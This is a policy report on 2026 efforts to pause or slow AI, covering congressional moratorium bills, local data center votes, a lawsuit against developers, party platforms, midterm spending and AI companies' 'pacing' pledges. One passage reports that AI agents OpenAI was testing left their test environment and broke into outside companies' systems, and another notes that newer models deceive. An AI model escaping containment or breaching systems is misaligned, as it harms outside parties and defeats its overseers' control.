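The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, is the most detailed attempt in Congress to stop part of the AI industry. It would stop anyone from building or upgrading a facility that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware, whatever its owner says it is for.

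Work could resume only after Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. The federal government would have to review AI products before release to ensure they did not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". Congress would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby residents would need the power to reject them.

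Few governments could guarantee all of this, and preventing job losses from AI may be impossible without stopping most uses of it. In practice the conditions would not be binding, because any later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting them. They are better understood as what Sanders wants in return for letting construction resume.

The bill is about AI itself as well as power and water. Its findings quote the 2023 letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, and *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites the letter's call for a six-month pause. The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws, so the ban would at first cover the whole world.

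The bill would slow frontier AI, perhaps severely, but not halt it, because companies could keep training models in the data centers they already had. Developers have relied on adding more and newer chips every year, and the ban on upgrades would prevent even replacements. Better algorithms would still allow some progress. By the definitions used here, the bill is a data center moratorium that its sponsors intend as a slowdown.

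Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, three months after the Senate one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) had ten sponsors that day. By August there were 15, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). They include members from Alabama and Tennessee as well as well-known progressives from New York and Michigan. This is a larger increase than the superintelligence ban has shown, but 15 sponsors are only about 3 percent of the House.

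States and towns have gone further than Congress. In early 2026 legislators in at least six states, including New York, Georgia and Vermont, proposed statewide moratoria on data centers. In April Maine's legislature passed one that would have covered data centers above 20 megawatts and lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in Jay. St. Charles, Missouri, had already adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, after residents objected to a large project near the wells that supply the city's drinking water.

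On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by a CNBC count that Political Wire reported. The industry lost nearly all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B, which found that opponents of data centers objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution. These results are in one sense more reliable than polls, because people were making binding decisions about their own communities. But measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the results don't show how a typical American town would vote.

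Whether these votes count as support for halting AI depends mostly on why people cast them. Quinnipiac's March poll can't show this, because fear of AI was not among the three reasons offered to opponents. In the AI Policy Institute's more useful June survey, opposition to a local data center fell by about a third when the alternative came with guardrails. One would not expect that drop if opponents mainly wanted to stop AI.

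Singapore and the Netherlands also restricted data centers before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody understood either decision as opposition to AI. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of the land and electricity they used, and began accepting applications again in 2022. The Dutch government imposed a nine-month stop on the largest facilities in February 2022.

Some opponents of data centers want to stop AI. Axios observed that Sanders and Steve Bannon had found common cause against data centers, and both men also fear superintelligence. Local electricity bills give them a way to recruit people who would never sign a statement about extinction. Their alliance with these residents could break up if companies agreed to pay for their own power plants, which would satisfy many residents without easing Sanders's other fears.

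The local votes should therefore not raise the score for a pause or a ban. Hundreds of refusals could still delay construction and raise its cost across the country, which could slow AI development substantially without most voters intending it.

### The lawsuit against the developers

On 12 November 2026 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court, Claims Journal reported. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which Congress has not done. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

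A lawsuit avoids the people who can block a bill, since a judge does not need the votes of 60 senators or the president's signature. California's Unfair Competition Law, the best known of the state's laws in this area, lets courts order a business to stop a practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Unfair" can be interpreted broadly, and executives have made the plaintiffs' case easier to argue by saying their products might kill everyone.

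The nonprofits still face serious obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under that law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet this test if it spent staff time responding to the threat, which may help the nonprofits. Courts have also declined to apply the law where doing so would require them to make complex economic policy, and a judge could easily decide that ordering a halt to frontier AI would do that. Any order would face appeals, and Congress could override it by law.

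American courts have stopped risky research before, though on a much smaller scale. In 1984 a federal judge blocked the University of California from spraying genetically modified bacteria on a potato field, after the activist Jeremy Rifkin and others sued. An appeals court upheld the order on that experiment because the government had not properly assessed the environmental effects, but refused to block all similar approvals. Researchers carried out the tests in 1987.

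Rifkin won by showing that a federal agency had skipped a required step. Public Citizen has no comparable omission to cite, because the AI companies are private and, in most of the United States, no law yet requires them to get approval before training a model. The court is therefore unlikely to order a halt. But if the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about the risks of unreleased models, and legislators could use them to write the next bill.

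## Party platforms, elections and the White House

Delegates at a party convention adopt a platform, a statement of the policies they support, and each policy is called a plank. No law requires the party's candidates to follow the platform. The Texas Tribune once described a Texas Republican platform as "unenforceable and largely ignored", because candidates pick the planks they like and distance themselves from the rest.

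Pledges still give some idea of what a party will do in power. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Robert Thomson, Terry Royed and colleagues compared more than 20,000 campaign pledges in 12 countries. Parties that entered government were significantly more likely to have their pledges fulfilled than parties that did not, and parties governing alone were the most likely. In 2024, for example, the national Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. He could do that without Congress, which a halt to AI would normally need.

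In Texas, the Republican Party's legislative priorities carry more force than the planks in its platform. Texas Republicans vote on each plank separately and adopt it by simple majority, according to the Republican Party of Texas' *Reports of the Permanent Rules, Platform and Resolutions, and Legislative Priorities Committees* (2026). They also vote on a committee's list of up to 15 legislative priorities, and a legislator who opposes an adopted priority risks formal censure. In August 2025, local party officials in Taylor County voted to censure State Representative Stan Lambert, partly for going against the priorities, according to a Republican Party of Texas resolution.

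### Party texts from 2024 to 2026

Neither national party proposed a halt in 2024. The Democratic platform mentioned AI only briefly. Republicans promised to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The national parties write platforms in presidential election years, so their next ones are due in 2028. Until then, state parties and the national committees can adopt their own positions.

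| Party text | Date | Demand | What the demand would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Republican platform | 2024 | Repeal of Biden's AI order | Nothing |
| Texas Republican resolution on state AI laws | 2025 | Freedom for states to regulate AI | Nothing |
| Michigan Democratic resolution | April 2026 | One-year moratorium while legislators write rules | Approval of new AI and cryptocurrency data centers |
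| Alaska Democratic platform | April 2026 | Research on the effects of AI and data centers | Nothing |
| Texas Republican platform, as the committee proposed it | June 2026 | Consent before AI uses a person's likeness or data; data centers to pay for their own infrastructure | Nothing |
| Texas Democratic platform | June 2026 | Pause until state rules are stronger | New data centers |
| Texas Republican resolution on data centers | No date given | Opposition until enforceable safeguards exist | New data centers with open-loop cooling |

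The Texas Democrats' plank calls for a data center moratorium that would end once a condition is met, San Antonio Current reported. Michigan Democrats instead called for a one-year moratorium, during which legislators would debate rules on "AI technology", according to the Michigan Democratic Party's *2026 MDP State Endorsement Convention* (2026). Theirs is the closest of these texts to a demand about AI itself, but the reasons they gave were electricity, water, land and secret negotiations with developers.

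Other Democratic bodies asked for less. The technology section of the Alaska Democratic Party's *Party Platform* (2026) supports research to prepare the state for AI and data centers. The platform also calls for pausing all pending permits to export liquefied natural gas until officials have new climate criteria, so the party was familiar with the idea of a conditional stop. The labor, business and education amendments in the California Democratic Party's *2026 State Endorsing Convention Floor Packet* (2026) deal with monopolies, small-business lending and school funding rather than frontier AI, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the state.

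The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the national party between conventions, had 42 proposed resolutions before it in April 2026. The titles in the DNC's *Proposed Resolutions for the Resolutions Committee* (2026) cover subjects from public beaches to abolishing the federal immigration agency ICE. None of the titles mentions AI, data centers or a pause.

Texas Republicans barely changed their main AI plank between 2024 and 2026. Both versions cover people's right to control their names, voices and personal data. The 2026 version adds signatures to that list and calls the right to protect them a "natural property right".

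Texas Republicans came closer to acting on data centers but then retreated. The committee that proposes the party's legislative priorities initially ranked AI regulation last of 15, according to KERA News' *Texas Republicans press for local control over spread of AI data centers* (2026). Its early proposals would have ended tax incentives for data centers and required them to generate their own power. San Antonio Current reported that the only mention of data centers in the party's final list was a ban on their using fresh water.

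In a separate resolution, the Republican Party of Texas goes further and opposes any more data centers with open-loop cooling, which does not keep recirculating the same water, until safeguards protect the power grid and water supplies. The party is in effect supporting a conditional moratorium on one type of data center, though most people would expect it to oppose any moratorium on business.

The Republican Party of Texas' *Resolution Opposing Federal Ban on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* cites Geoffrey Hinton and other experts as warning that unchecked AI "poses a profound risk to humanity itself". It concludes that Congress should let states regulate AI, but does not ask anyone to stop building it.

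No major American party body seems to have endorsed a halt to AI development. Data center moratoria have reached step 4 on this report's scale in Texas and Michigan because a major party backs them there, but a pause, a conditional moratorium on frontier AI and a ban on superintelligence have not reached that step.

Judging by the main British examples, parties abroad have not gone further. In their 2024 manifestos, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, and the Greens wanted a "precautionary" approach to regulation. Labour won the election, but its manifesto gives the government no mandate for a ban. Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence is his own proposal rather than his party's.

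### Divisions within the parties

Democrats disagree about whether to stop AI development or regulate it. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the superintelligence ban with Sanders, but no other member seems to have joined them. Ocasio-Cortez's data center moratorium has 15 House sponsors, about 7 percent of House Democrats. Others, such as Lori Trahan, are working with Republicans on a national safety law. The Democratic governors of California, New York and Maine have vetoed or weakened stricter bills.

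People also disagree about what the danger is. In Gage (2026), *The AI factions*, the director of the progressive Higher Ground Institute separates an "AI Safety" faction, which fears that advanced AI could be catastrophic, from "AI Populists", who think the problem is who controls it. Public ownership or taxation of the technology might satisfy populists, but someone who expects superintelligence to escape human control would still want it stopped.

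The safety faction is divided too. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead. The division matters for a halt because much of the faction's campaign money comes from Anthropic, which would have to stop its own frontier development.

Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck are the best-known Republican supporters of a ban on superintelligence. They have large audiences but hold no office, and Gage found that the populist Republicans closest to them had no AI campaign fund of their own. In Congress, Josh Hawley has gone as far as proposing mandatory testing. A Republican senator who wanted to back a halt would have to oppose the president and then run in the next primary without a wealthy group's help.

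Data centers divide the parties in Congress more clearly than AI safety does. Newsweek rated every member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on five areas of AI policy. Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, while the parties were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. The similar safety scores are encouraging for a bipartisan testing law, but they are weak evidence of how members view a halt, since members of both parties could take safety seriously and still reject one.

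Texas Republicans moved quickly once they risked losing votes over data centers. Ken Paxton, the party's candidate for the US Senate, had voted in 2013 for a tax exemption that helped start the state's data center boom. The Texas Tribune reported that during the 2026 campaign he wanted to end such tax breaks and said he would support a ban on AI data centers in rural areas, which Governor Greg Abbott had also suggested. Paxton's Democratic opponent, James Talarico, had already proposed a broad set of tighter regulations.

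### The president's case against a slowdown

Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, arguing that whoever leads in AI wins. Amodei and other company heads called for one the same month.

The argument against a unilateral American halt is a serious one. The first country to develop much more capable AI might use it to design weapons, break into other countries' networks and speed up its own research, and a rival would then struggle to catch up. If only the United States stopped, it would give up this advantage without avoiding the danger, because a Chinese company could build the same system somewhat later and perhaps less carefully. The leading country also has the most influence over any international rules. On this view, a president who cares about safety should want American companies to stay ahead.

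The larger a country's lead, the weaker the argument is against a temporary pause. A country nine months ahead could stop for six months and still be about three months ahead, if its rival kept the same pace and learned nothing from the leader. But nobody can measure the lead that precisely, and a president who overestimated it could not undo the mistake.

The argument is much weaker against a verified joint halt, since neither country would fall behind. It also does not count against building a pause mechanism, which leaves companies free to continue for now. Its most doubtful assumption is that the winner could control what it built. Trump's critics think a country gains nothing by building superintelligence first if it then loses control of it, and most of the disagreement about a halt is about how likely that loss of control is.

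On 29 September, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord is not specifically about systems that surpass humans. Its commitments are voluntary. In early December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

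None of this requires a company to stop or slow down. The accord could make a halt less likely by giving Congress a reason to wait to see whether voluntary audits work. But the auditors could later help check whether companies had kept a promise to pause. The accord also suggests that Trump objects more to delay than to oversight, and so could still sign a safety law.

### AI money in the midterms

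Several groups, mostly super PACs, spent heavily on the November 2026 elections to influence AI policy. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state ones, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

| Group | Main backers | Aim | General election record |
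|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation under one federal law | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | Making AI industry money a political liability | All five candidates it opposed lost |
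| Tomorrow Together | Run by Democratic campaign veterans | Making Democrats the party that confronts the industry | All six candidates it opposed lost |

According to Gage's description of their aims, none of these groups was campaigning for a halt, so a "pro-safety" victory was a victory for regulation.

Safety and populist groups also outspent pro-industry ones, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million in Gage's count. This is some evidence against the idea that industry money will always defeat AI regulation, though Anthropic, which backed the safety side, is part of the industry too.

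The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. The industry network Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry network defeated the candidate it disliked most but did not replace him with an opponent of regulation.

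In the general election, its largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about a data center than the cost of living. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported.

White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that cryptocurrency and AI groups together lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures mostly reflect cryptocurrency money, since AI groups accounted for less than a third of the $250 million. In her longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), she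 attributed the groups' winning records to races their candidates were always going to win.

The populist groups' perfect record of 11 successes is less impressive than it looks. It counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates they opposed were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the national swing are hard to separate. Public First's results are hard to interpret for the same reason, since its candidates won or lost largely along party lines.

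### Whether voters were voting about AI

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is much higher than surveys from 2023 would suggest, when most Americans rarely worried about AI. But respondents could name several factors, and Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that more named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The question also combined AI with data centers, so the 56 percent includes voters angry about electricity bills as well as those afraid of extinction.

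Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had records as AI boosters. Newsweek did not compare them with the Republicans who kept their seats, and many Republicans in Congress lean toward boosting AI, so the figure is not good evidence on its own that supporting AI lost them votes.

Commentators disagreed about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought anger over data centers had helped Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right if the issue helped Democrats but they would have won without it.

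The clearest test of support for any kind of stop was the race for governor of Texas. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic nominee, campaigned for an immediate data center moratorium and defeated Abbott, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). She took the position in a conservative state and did not suffer for it, which meets the Overton window's standard. The national swing probably helped her, and the candidates differed less than it first appears, because Abbott had himself ordered regulators to pause data center permits. The regulators began issuing permits again after he lost, The Texas Tribune reported.

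Hinojosa can act soon after she takes office in January. During the campaign she argued that a governor could impose a moratorium by emergency order until the legislature met, according to Courier Texas' *Texas Democrats call for more data center accountability*. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the data center capacity planned in the United States. Companies could build elsewhere, so a state moratorium would slow frontier AI by less than this figure suggests.

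A ban on superintelligence has not had a comparable test. Sanders was not up for re-election, and Casar's Texas district is safely Democratic. A candidate in a close race would have to campaign on a ban and win to show that ordinary politicians can safely support one.

### Who can block a halt from January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They will be able to investigate the administration, block Trump's nominees and challenge him over spending, according to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. They will also be able to stop any federal law that would override state AI rules.

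The change ends Republican leaders' power to block votes on AI bills. Hawley's testing bill, for example, has been waiting in the Senate Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz, a Republican who supported the freeze on state AI laws. A Democrat will now chair the committee and decide whether to schedule the bill. Committees can also demand documents from AI companies, which could draw attention to dangers the public has not heard about.

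A Senate filibuster or a presidential veto could still block a halt. Hashim estimated on the morning after the election that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Even if all of them supported a halt, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so they would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives.

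Such calculations overstate a halt's chances because they assume that Democrats agree on one. A safety law is much more likely. According to Newsroom America, Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill regulating frontier models in early 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it. Passing such a bill would show that Congress can act on frontier AI, but, like the state safety laws, it could also reduce demand for a halt.

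## Calls for a slowdown from AI companies and their staff

AI companies could slow down without a vote in Congress or the president's signature. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. The Future of Life Institute quoted this in its letter a month later and said that point had come. In April, Sam Altman told an MIT audience that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he did not promise to wait.

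In a policy adopted in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

### Support that depends on rivals

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had described the same obstacle in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis told Bloomberg he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. On a panel with him, Amodei said he would prefer slower progress, but that it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he thought, the pace would mostly be up to him and Hassabis, and they could work it out. But in an essay later that month, Amodei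 called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable.

Anthropic returned to the subject on 4 June in *When AI Builds Itself*, saying it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The extra time would let society catch up with the technology, along with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Anthropic thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reported that the company planned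 to study how a coordinated pause might work.

That week, OpenAI also made its support for a slowdown depend on global coordination, according to the technology site gentic.news.

### The staff petition of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into outside companies' systems, which made the danger seem less theoretical to many people in the industry. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the group had grown to more than 1,200 by the next day, including senior executives.

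The signatories wrote that industry and governments "may need the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supported their request, pointed out when he reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Anthropic co-founders Amodei, Kaplan and Jack Clark signed the petition, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the "need to pace" AI with White House officials.

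Anthropic supplied 47 percent of the petition's signatures, although Google and Meta each employ many times more people. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, shows 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The petition is good evidence of opinion at Anthropic and OpenAI, but little evidence of what the typical Google or Meta employee thinks. Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, withheld their names.

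### The calls of September 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went beyond the petition in early September. He wrote in a blog post, *An Alien Mind*, that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

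On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He cited the July incident and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

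Amodei divided the plan into steps according to who would have to agree:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with ways of checking that each side complies.

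He thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Newer models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believed an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of the 2023 letter could reply that it also called for regulators and auditors, which would have been useful by 2026 however simple the models were in 2023.

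The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. Altman accepted that the shift toward safety would have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei's plan was the most detailed, according to Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. OpenAI also committed to admitting evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

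On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman said these limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow", quoted in Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal would limit AI's capability but not the speed of its development, so companies could keep racing until they reached the limit. They would also have to agree on how to measure that limit. Altman had taken employees through three pacing proposals in October, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that getting all the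 leading developers to agree on one would be hard.

### Pausing now, pausing together and preparing to pause

An executive who seems to support a pause may mean any of these:

- **A pause now.** Developers should stop, whatever their rivals do.
- **A pause if rivals also pause.** Developers should stop once they can be confident that the others will.
- **A pause mechanism.** Governments and companies should build the means to stop together, and decide later whether to use them.

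| Date in 2026 | Who | What they supported | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis | A pause | Every other company and country joins |
| 4 June | Anthropic | The option to slow or pause | A way to coordinate worldwide |
| June | OpenAI | A slowdown | Global coordination |
| 28 July | 1,134 employees | Tools for slowing development | None, since nobody would slow down yet |
| 12 September | Amodei | A slower pace | None for evaluators; agreement for industry-wide limits |
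| 30 November | Altman and Brockman | Limits on superintelligence relative to people | Agreement among developers |

None of these people called for their own company to pause immediately regardless of what others did. Supporting a mechanism doesn't commit someone to a pause later, either. Amodei signed the July petition, yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He would stop only if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

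Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who used a car to explain the difference between pausing AI and pacing it. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour. Many people who want to pace AI would still accept progress that is very fast by historical standards.

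The value of a conditional promise to stop depends on what the companies prefer. Axios described them as facing a prisoner's dilemma. In its strict form, each company does better by racing whether or not its rival stops, so both race, even though both would be better off if neither did. A promise to stop if others stop is then worthless without penalties, because each company would gain by breaking it. The situation Hassabis described is easier to solve. If each company wants to stop once the others do, they mainly need reliable information about one another, which evaluators inside each company could help provide.

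Public statements can't show which of these is right, because a company that planned to cheat would also say it was willing to stop. Accepting inspections is better evidence, and accepting penalties in advance would be better still.

American companies also have a legal reason to hesitate. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a private agreement to delay new models could look like a violation. This obstacle is real, but it also gives an excuse to executives who would rather not slow down. The government could remove the obstacle by authorizing or requiring the agreement.

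### The dispute over motives

Critics suspected Anthropic's motives from the start. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that, days before its June proposal, the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Warning that a product may soon improve itself beyond human control also advertises how capable the product is. A slowdown might also help the leading companies by making it harder for smaller rivals to catch up.

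David Sacks, an investor whom Trump chose as his AI adviser in 2024, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would favor it. In August 2026 he said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Amodei defended himself in a long post on X (Fortune, 2026).

Musk's record gives the suspicion some support. He incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter, which he signed. A six-month pause by OpenAI would have given xAI time to catch up.

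The main reply is that the fears are older than the financial interests. Amodei co-wrote a paper on the risks of AI accidents in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The staff petition is harder to explain as marketing, because 267 of the signatories got no public credit, and many of the others presumably own shares that a long slowdown could make less valuable. These points don't rule out mixed motives, but a profitable warning can still be true, so the evidence about the danger matters more than who benefits from the warning.

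Another criticism is that the statements require nothing of the companies. The site gentic.news called the demand for global coordination a hedge, since the companies could seem responsible by supporting a slowdown in principle while they kept accelerating, knowing that the condition was unlikely to be met. This was reasonable in June, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had offered to do anything alone. It became less convincing once both had delayed some of their work without waiting for China or each other. The site had suggested watching whether any leading company paused its training unilaterally in 2026, and OpenAI did so within about two months.

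Critics who want a halt object that the companies are still racing. Anthropic calls its strategy a "Race to the Top", in which it aims to show that careful practices can succeed commercially so that competitors copy them. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and that even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate. Whether the strategy reduces risk depends on whether safety practices spread faster than the pressure to compete, which nobody has measured.

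### Industry figures who oppose a slowdown

Some prominent people in the industry reject even a pause mechanism. On the day the staff petition appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for making "personal superintelligence" broadly available to guard against a future in which a few companies and governments control AI, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The same worry applies to a pause mechanism, because whoever operated it would have great power over everyone else's technology. Mowshowitz concedes this but takes it as a reason to design the mechanism carefully. Spreading access would also not reduce the risk of losing human control, and might increase it by enabling more people to make a serious mistake.

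Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in 2025 that AI is safer when companies develop it openly rather than in private. Outside researchers can find flaws that a company's own staff miss, but a company that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download can't take it back. Huang has a financial interest, since a slowdown would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

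The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would cost lives that the technology could have saved. Amodei can't easily dismiss this, because he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a one-year delay cost 10 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it cost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than

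10 million / 8 billion = 0.125 percent.

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent and thinks an extra year of research would remove a tenth of that risk should therefore accept the delay, but someone who thinks the risk is close to zero, or that the year would be wasted, should not. The Internet Governance Project is closer to the second view. It has published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system.

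### Which companies have slowed down

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after the July incident. The pause was apparently partial, since Axios wrote that it covered parts of the company's frontier development. OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September. A company can stop training one model while it finishes and sells another, so customers may see no slowdown.

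On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Models already on sale stayed available. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

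He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Compared with rivals that may be true. Compared with Anthropic's own past, it is a small change. METR, the nonprofit that evaluates the company's models from inside, found in November that they were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If they improved exactly twice as fast and the delay cost six full weeks of progress in a year, Anthropic would still advance at

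2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8

times its earlier pace.

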